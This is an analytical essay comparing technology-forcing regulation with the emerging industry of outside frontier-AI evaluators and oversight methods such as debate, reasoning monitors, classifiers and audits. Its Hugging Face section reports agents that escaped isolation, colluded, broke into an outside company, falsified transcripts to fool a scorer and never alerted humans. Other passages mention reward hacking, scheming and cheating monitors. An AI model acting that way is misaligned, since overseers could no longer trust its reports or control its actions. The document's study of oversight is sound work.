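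DuPont's new interests also affected its advice to lawmakers. The company had planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs, a group of substitutes that still did some damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 a DuPont spokesman urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready for every use. Congress limited HCFCs anyway. A regulated firm may be reliable when it says its old product can be replaced, but still have good reason to play down alternatives to its new one.

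DuPont's chemicals also replaced much less of the old market than the company had expected. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) estimates that only about 15 percent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals switched to HFCs. Other technologies, better containment and doing without accounted for the remaining 85 percent. Andersen helped organise the phase-out, so he is not a neutral source, but Maxwell and Briscoe describe the same trend in electronics. Manufacturers there switched to water-based cleaning, or to soldering methods that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont, which lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

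Much of the innovation therefore came from companies that used CFCs. AT&T announced a water-based cleaning method in January 1988. Carmakers jointly promised to adopt HFC-134a before anyone was producing it commercially, which gave chemical companies the confidence to invest. Outside suppliers played a smaller role, although equipment for recovering and recycling refrigerant from car air conditioners brought in more than $2 billion within a year.

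### How much a handful of cases can prove

| Case | Suppliers | Maturity of the device | Patents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck antilock, 1975 | Ten competing manufacturers in 1973 | Proven on aircraft, little use on trucks | No single holder; one supplier licensed Fiat's design | Frequent failures; court suspended the requirement |
| Table-saw brake | One main patent holder, which also sold saws | Working product | Mainly SawStop, then its new owner | Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 |
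| Airbag inflators | Three large makers, including Takata | Airbags established, propellant newer | No known role in the defect | Mandate stayed; recalls at 19 carmakers |
| CFC substitutes | Mostly CFC makers and users themselves | Identified in the 1970s, not in commercial production | DuPont and other producers | Near-total phase-out |

The CFC phase-out shows that a mandate can succeed without independent suppliers developing the main replacement. The truck brake case shows that even ten competing suppliers may not produce a device that works in service. Takata's airbags show that a device can come into general use and still have a dangerous defect.

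The table's four cases are far too few to support claims about what usually happens. Even if each of the first three features had only two possible values, there would be eight combinations to compare. SawStop and Engelhard differed in how they used their patents, but also in their products, regulators and the politics of their time. Any of these differences could explain why one rule survived and the other did not.

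These four cases were also chosen to illustrate particular problems or exceptions, so adding them to converters and airbags does not produce a success rate. To estimate one, a researcher would have to list every technology-forcing rule that an agency proposed over some period, including those it abandoned, and record the state of the supplier industry before looking at how each rule turned out.

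## Firms and institutes that test and audit frontier AI

The outside companies and institutes that work with frontier AI developers mostly provide assessments, whereas catalyst makers sold carmakers a device to fit to the exhaust pipe. Some tests measure a model's abilities, such as hacking into a network. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. Assessors may also review a company's safety procedures, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains.

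The table lists some of the best-known assessors of frontier models, with developers they have worked with.

| Assessor | Type | Main subject | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US non-profit | Whether AI agents can act on their own and escape control | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon |
| Apollo Research | London research organisation | Deception and hidden aims | OpenAI, Anthropic |
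| SecureBio | US non-profit | Help with biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic |
| Irregular | Company | Skill at cyberattacks | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Gray Swan | Company | Whether users can trick a model past its safeguards | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture, a consulting firm | Model behaviour and safeguards | Anthropic |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK government | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI, Anthropic |
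| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | National-security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic |

### METR and the other specialist testers

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It wants to know whether their developers are on course to lose control of them. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

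CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, but in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AISI, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the donations, so a lack of money may no longer limit its growth.

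METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete, in terms of the time the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR also examines developers' own safety work. In October and November 2026 it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned behaviour and one on automated research. In another project, METR reports, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found a number of new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot study of the risk that agents inside these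 companies might act against their developers' wishes, according to METR's *Why donate?*

In October 2026 METR became an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

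Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is currently reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and may publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

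OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) reports that Apollo's part involves six people for four months. He praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

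Commercial testers can raise money from investors as well as donors. Irregular, an Israeli company, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs competitions that pay people to make models break their rules. It also sells software that protects AI systems, so it both assesses models and makes oversight tools.

### Government institutes

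The British institute started in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million of public money. It and its American counterpart were originally called the AI Safety Institute. In November 2024 they published their first joint assessment, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, they tested its biological, cyber and software abilities and compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The updated Claude model completed 36 percent of the apprentice-level cyber tasks. Testers also got past its safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused to give.

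Later models are far more capable, so those scores are now useful mainly as an example of what a government assessor can publish. The institutes ran the same tests on competing models, so buyers and regulators can compare the results. Developers' reports on their own models are harder to compare because each developer chooses its own tests.

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline a test. California's Air Resources Board, which tested the Volvo in 1976, enforced emission limits as well as measuring exhaust. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI concentrates on national-security risks, and that industry sources had told the *New York Times* that the government had sidelined it.

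### Consultants, certifiers and insurers

Large professional firms have staff and experience in checking other companies' records, but much less experience with frontier models. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluations. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to put at least $1 billion into AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty plans to evaluate models, try to defeat their safeguards and check whether they behave as intended. As of mid-October, this work was still at an early stage, and Faculty had less access than METR.

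Certification firms and insurers have so far been involved with frontier AI more as advisers than as assessors. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for the field, included people from UL Solutions, which certifies the safety of consumer and industrial products, and from the AI Underwriting Company. The AI Underwriting Company is a start-up that insures AI agents and has them tested against a standard it wrote. Its customers are mainly businesses that sell or use agents, rather than companies that train frontier models.

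An insurer has reason to want an accurate assessment because it pays if the assessor misses something. But insurers have less need to find out how large AI risks are if they are allowed to exclude them from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to settle insurers' requests about such exclusions.

### How large the assurance industry is

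*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms in the wider AI assurance industry supplied goods and services in the UK. They employed about 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy (the value of what they produced minus the cost of what they bought in). That is about 24 workers and £1.9 million per firm.

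Only 84 of the 524 firms specialized in AI assurance, while the other 440 sold it alongside other work. Even the smaller number is a poor guide to how many firms can test frontier models. A specialist might check whether a bank's lending software treats applicants fairly. For this it needs the bank's records and a good knowledge of discrimination law, but it doesn't need to know how to get an AI agent to reveal that it can break out of a test environment.

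Vals AI, which measures how well models perform on tasks from particular industries, has grown by serving ordinary business users. It went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Its tests cover the newest models, but a law firm choosing a model mainly wants to know which one drafts contracts best.

Frontier auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, requires "deep, secure access to non-public information" about a developer's systems and practices. They write that most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best practice they found at the time. The second requires more inside information, less reliance on the developer's word and an assessment of the whole company. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company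 only at the highest level.

Embedded evaluators have had more access since then, but qualified people are still scarce. Hatheway writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. A firm that checks lending software cannot easily move into this work by hiring a few of these researchers. California has passed a law to create a register of AI auditors, which may eventually show how many firms offer to evaluate frontier systems.

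### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research published an investigation on 26 August 2026 that gives an unusually full account of what outside assessors can do. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent had to exploit a particular software weakness to obtain a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

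OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work. Their report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what had happened on its own network and Hugging Face's (OpenAI, 2026).

They spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan allowed two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they received:

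- about 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had used;
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with their written reasoning;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- free use of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000.

The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of one of the main organisers. They also waited until that visit to run the search that showed how many agents had falsified their own records.

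ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its exercises cannot be solved, because the target program cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

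Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they set out to deceive it, although OpenAI had never switched on that check. About 700 agents joined in breaking into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Some agents also found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript showed an agent telling the computer to print "REAL" and the computer replying "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found such falsifications, all of them small tests, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. They found a few agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

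Because OpenAI had selected the transcripts, the investigators checked whether important ones were missing. They picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is a reasonable test for a large gap. If 5 percent of the messages had come from agents with no transcript, the chance of drawing none of them would have been $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. But the sample came from OpenAI's copy of the board, so it could not reveal messages missing from that copy. The investigators also found signs in the transcripts that agents had communicated elsewhere, though apparently much less.

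### What METR and Redwood could not check

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what those models did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether its repairs were adequate. The investigators also could not ask how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

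OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of it. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to break into its systems after 13 July. Those events may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging the company's safety, because they would show how long the behaviour went on and how much control the agents gained.

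About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators could read what the model had written but could not prompt it again. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and closed it to its own researchers too. The investigators therefore could not use the most direct test of an explanation, running the model again with one condition changed. For example, if agents did not cheat when every exercise had a solution, that would be strong evidence that the impossible exercises had triggered the cheating.

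OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. Readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

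Three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had also been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have caught one.

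## Who develops the methods for overseeing frontier AI

Many oversight methods come from AI developers, as did the model that METR and Redwood used to read the transcripts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed several of the best-known methods, and some work only if the developer builds them into training.

### Debate, weak supervision and critique

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A judge who could never check a whole argument may still be able to check the one step that the other side attacks. Without debate, a judge with limited time can settle only questions whose answers come with a short proof, a class called NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which is probably a much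 larger class and includes working out who wins many long games. In a small experiment where debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 percent to 88.9 percent.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how the developer would use these debates to train both systems. A person judges each debate, and the verdict sets the reward for both systems. The systems may learn to be honest, provided that honest arguments tend to win.

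Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried debate training at Google DeepMind on a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The model played two parts, solving a maths problem and then criticising the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's was $1-r$. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, a form of what researchers call reward hacking. With one, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate recovered

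$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length.

Debate may not help every judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes did worse. This is compatible with the DeepMind result, which concerned how thousands of verdicts affect the model in training, but it is a reason for caution about using AI models as judges.

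Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker model's answers to teach a stronger one, in the hope that the stronger model will learn the task without copying the weaker one's mistakes. Such a method would be useful if people one day have to train systems that know more than they do. OpenAI researchers set out the approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Anthropic has since had its Claude models look for better ways to do it.

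OpenAI built an early critique model, CriticGPT, to find errors in code. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of the altered code.

Its successor is in daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that it reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 a day from outside users. At OpenAI, programmers change their code in response to about 53 percent of its comments. The team wants the reviewer to comment only when

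$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{check}}-P(\text{wrong})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}>0.$$

Suppose a missed bug would cost $200, checking a comment costs $10, and a false alarm does another $30 of damage through lost trust. A code reviewer should then comment when the chance of a real bug is above about 17 percent. During training, a false alarm wastes nobody's time, so OpenAI wants a checker that flags far more. A code reviewer that an outside company designed for programmers would therefore be a poor fit for training.

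### Monitors, classifiers, probes and automated audits

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check that reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI was among the first to report results from this kind of monitoring. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), models that exploit flaws in their training or manipulate data often write explicitly in their reasoning that they are doing so.

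OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's monitoring system. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work.

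IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checked tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them staged by OpenAI's testers, and none triggered the most serious alerts. But the company did not monitor every training and test run in which models used tools. It has said its monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if the monitoring had been running.

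Chain-of-thought monitoring may not last. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists the conditions it depends on. The model must need written reasoning for hard tasks, and that reasoning must be readable and reflect what the model is actually computing. The monitor must recognise harm from the reasoning, and do so better than a monitor that sees only the model's actions. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models.

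Safety classifiers are models that block harmful requests and answers. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a written description of what is allowed and forbidden. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checks what the user types and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) checks answers in the context of the conversation and sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifier that uses more compute. It also adds probes, simple detectors that read the model's activations (the numbers inside it) rather than the text.

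Probes come from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Both university researchers and AI developers have contributed to this field. The acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credit a Google team with adding probes to the versions of Gemini that customers use.

Automated behavioural auditing replaces a human tester with an AI one. In Anthropic's tool Petri, released in October 2025, an "auditor" model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test over several turns. A "judge" model then scores the transcripts for deception, flattery, help with harmful requests and other faults. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

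Such audits can miss serious misalignment. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

| Method | Origin | Who runs it on advanced models | Could an outsider sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | OpenAI, 2018 | Google DeepMind, in research | Hardly, because the developer has to build it into training |
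| Weak-to-strong training | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, in research | Hardly, because the developer has to build it into training |
| Critique models | CriticGPT: OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, on its own and customers' code | Yes for code review, less easily for training |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | OpenAI and others | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Yes, if the developer shares the raw reasoning |
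| Safety classifiers | Constitutional version: Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes if they read text; probes need access to activations |
| Interpretability | Universities and developers | OpenAI and Google, mainly as probes | Yes, with access to the model's internals |
| Automated auditing | Petri: Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, UK AISI | Yes, but Petri is free |

### Why developers do most of this work themselves

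A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its output. To read its activations, an outsider needs either the weights (the numbers set during training) or a developer willing to record the activations and share them. Debate requires control of training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep their two-player training stable, and spent about half of the training on the critic. A company that sold debate as a product would have to make decisions like these within a developer's training run, which is the developer's most expensive project.

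Training decisions can also ruin a monitor that another team depends on. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let automated graders score the reasoning of some recent models during training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the non-profit Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had done damage. Although Redwood could assess the evidence afterwards, only OpenAI could have kept the reasoning away from the graders.

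Computing power is another obstacle. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. An outside company running such a system on its own machines would need that much capacity, as well as a live copy of everything the models were doing.

Developers have reasons to keep this material secret. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could train their own models on raw reasoning, which sometimes contains dangerous information left out of the final answer. Anthropic says it would generally try to tell outside evaluators about a model's architecture if the information mattered a great deal to a risk assessment, but it also warns of accidental leaks. METR has received raw reasoning under agreed terms from the companies in its pilot study. A company selling monitoring software would need the same access to every new model for as long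 as the developer used the product.

Outside companies also recruit from the developers, where most of the qualified researchers work. Goodfire advertised in 2025 that its team came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Catalyst makers had a much easier start than independent suppliers of AI oversight. Their chemistry and their experience with precious metals lay outside the carmakers' expertise, whereas critics, monitors and auditors are AI models, and frontier developers know better than anyone how to train those. OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as the AI that writes the code it checks. A catalyst maker could also buy a car and run its exhaust through a prototype without seeing the engine's design, but nobody can buy an unreleased AI model to test oversight methods on.

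The analogy fits some oversight methods better than others. A classifier that filters a model's output is like a catalytic converter in an exhaust pipe, in that an outsider can build one without knowing anything about the model. Training by debate is more like redesigning the engine, because it changes the model itself. Carmakers took on more of the work as emission control shifted towards electronics. AI developers may likewise take on more of the oversight work if models' written reasoning becomes less informative and developers rely more on probes.

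### Automated researchers and the price of a fix

Developers may also soon get oversight research very cheaply. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported an Anthropic study in which AI agents reduced all ten of the faults they worked on. These included deception, flattery, invented facts and giving in to users who try to trick a model past its safeguards.

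For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method had closed:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

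A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 75 percent of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. Because that mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, an agent could not score well by fixing one and ignoring the others.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

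For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is stronger evidence about cost. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day, though the agents' figure excludes the computing needed to train the models.

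In one test involving a frontier model, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72 percent. The study did not test whether the gains would last through extended further training on other tasks.

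An outside seller might expect to benefit from cheap research as much as its customers do, but the cost of letting an outsider in does not fall with the cost of research. Suppose a developer could do a piece of work itself for $c$, and that giving an outsider access costs it $s$ in security checks, legal work and the risk of leaks. A seller that spends $F$ on development and has $n$ customers can cover its costs only at a price $p$ for which

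$$\frac{F}{n}\le p\le c-s.$$

Suppose the seller's research costs $6 million ($F$) and it has five customers. Each developer could do the work itself for $2 million ($c$), and letting the seller in would cost it $500,000 ($s$). The seller then needs $1.2 million from each customer and can charge up to $1.5 million. If automation cuts everyone's research costs by 90 percent, the seller needs only $120,000 from each customer, but a developer can do the work itself for $200,000. That is less than the cost of letting the seller in, so the developer would refuse the product even if it were free.

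Independent suppliers may do better selling tests than fixes. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents needed benchmarks to work towards, and methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. The paper suggests that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for promising methods. It adds that new or rare faults may have no benchmark at all. Someone has to write tests for these faults, and a test is harder to game if the developer has never seen it. The study did not cover work that people cannot easily check, such as scalable oversight itself, where a wrong result could go unnoticed.

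### Outside tool makers and free tools

Outsiders have contributed to methods for overseeing frontier models, usually in partnership with a developer. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a joint paper on training models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Its title is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, according to *When AIs Scheme* (2026), a personal blog post. The paper also reported that some models' reasoning was drifting away from normal English, which Davies and Bearman cite as a threat to monitoring. Deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts, is OpenAI's own technique. Apollo helped develop oversight of a frontier model, but it did not sell OpenAI a method that OpenAI lacked.

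Goodfire comes closest to a catalyst maker, because it sells interpretability as a product. It has raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and Anthropic invested in an earlier round. When it announced the funding, it named as partners Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, which suggests that much of its market lies outside frontier developers' safety work. In February 2026 Goodfire described how to record the activations of a model with a trillion parameters, so the size of frontier models need not prevent outsiders from working on them. Its November agreement with OpenAI may give it access to closed models, but as an evaluator rather than a supplier.

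Which models a tool can examine depends on the data it needs. Transluce's Docent, which helps people search long records of agents' work, needs only text, so it can handle transcripts from closed models. An earlier Transluce tool for inspecting individual neurons needed access to a model's internals, and it used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AISI for writing and running tests, can query both closed and open models. So can Petri, which Anthropic tried on 14 leading models before releasing it and also used in a collaboration with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would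 see its results as neutral. Petri is now an independent tool in regular use on frontier models, but it began inside a developer and nobody pays for it, so a company selling a rival product would need one good enough to compete with a free tool.

Other tools developers have released are harder for outsiders to use on frontier models. Anthropic published the software behind its automated researchers, and its fellows released a similar agent in March 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports tests of that agent on flattery and political bias. Both tools work by training the model they are meant to fix, so outsiders can use them mainly on open models. OpenAI has published much of its test suite for monitorability, although some tests rely on private data. An outside company can run the public tests on an open model today, but to run them on GPT-6 Astra it would need OpenAI's permission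 to read the raw reasoning.

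## Whether outside AI assessors are independent and competent

An outside assessor depends on a developer for access, and a developer that dislikes the assessor's report can refuse access next time. Engelhard ran a similar risk when it contradicted Chrysler, but it could still sell catalysts to Ford and General Motors. An AI assessor has only a handful of developers to work with, and it may need their cooperation even if it doesn't depend on them for money.

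### Who pays and who grants access

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most assessment organisations, according to Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for METR and Apollo Research. Developers negotiate each contract separately and usually keep the terms confidential, including those on the right to publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. The public therefore cannot find out who else those assessors work for, or whether they used to work for Google.

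*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, similarly describes developers deciding when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, and giving them only the minimum information necessary. The forum also admits that assessment lacks sustainable funding, although its members could afford to pay for it.

The table shows what some assessors could lose by offending a developer.

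| Assessor | Main source of money | What a developer could take away |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, and no money from AI companies | Access and free use of models |
| Irregular | Investors, and developers that use its tests | Contracts and access |
| Faculty | Accenture's consulting business | Evaluation work and access |
| UK AISI | The British government, about £66 million a year | Access to unreleased models |

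One agreement can matter a great deal to an organisation as small as Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues put its staff at roughly 15 to 20 in January 2026. Its November agreement with OpenAI involves six people for four months. Unless Apollo has grown a good deal, about a third of its staff will need other work if OpenAI does not renew.

The right to publish varies even between assessors of the same company, since Anthropic can block SecureBio's findings but not METR's.

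Assessors' staff may also be cautious for personal reasons, because developers are the main employers in their field. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day could hurt her chances by offending it, even if her current employer would lose nothing. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and assessors in either direction.

METR's refusal of company money removes the financial risk, but an assessor that cares only about safety can still have a reason to soften a report. Let $v$ be the extra good that blunt wording does compared with mild wording, and $A$ the good that one year of access does. If the relationship would otherwise last $T$ years and bluntness adds a chance $r$ of ending it now, the blunt version does more good when

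$$v>rAT.$$

Suppose access is worth 1 unit a year to an assessor, the relationship would last five years, and being blunt adds a 5 percent chance of losing that access. The expected loss from being blunt is 0.25 units. Publishing a finding that could stop a dangerous release might be worth 3 units, so the assessor publishes it. Calling a known weakness "serious" instead of "notable" might be worth only 0.1, so the assessor writes "notable". The pressure to keep access therefore affects tone and emphasis well before it affects major findings. METR and Redwood's investigators described something similar when they admitted that worry about future invitations had affected some of their drafting.

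### Unwelcome findings and what followed

Their report on the Hugging Face attack is the clearest recent case of outsiders publishing something a developer would rather people didn't read. OpenAI did not end its relationship with METR, and the two signed a new agreement in November.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI had invited the investigation and chosen its scope, and the attack was already public. Dropping METR afterwards would have drawn heavy criticism. A developer that declined to renew a confidential contract would face much less, and outsiders might never hear of it. The public record is therefore more likely to include assessors who kept their access after speaking out than those who lost it.

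Government institutes have also published unwelcome results, including the British and American institutes' 2024 findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say the institutes' tests have found problems that developers then fixed before release, which gives developers a practical reason to invite the institutes back even after criticism.

Competing developers can test each other too, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Each has the necessary expertise and does not need fees from the other. But each gains if its competitor looks unsafe, and may hold back criticism if it expects the competitor to criticize it in return.

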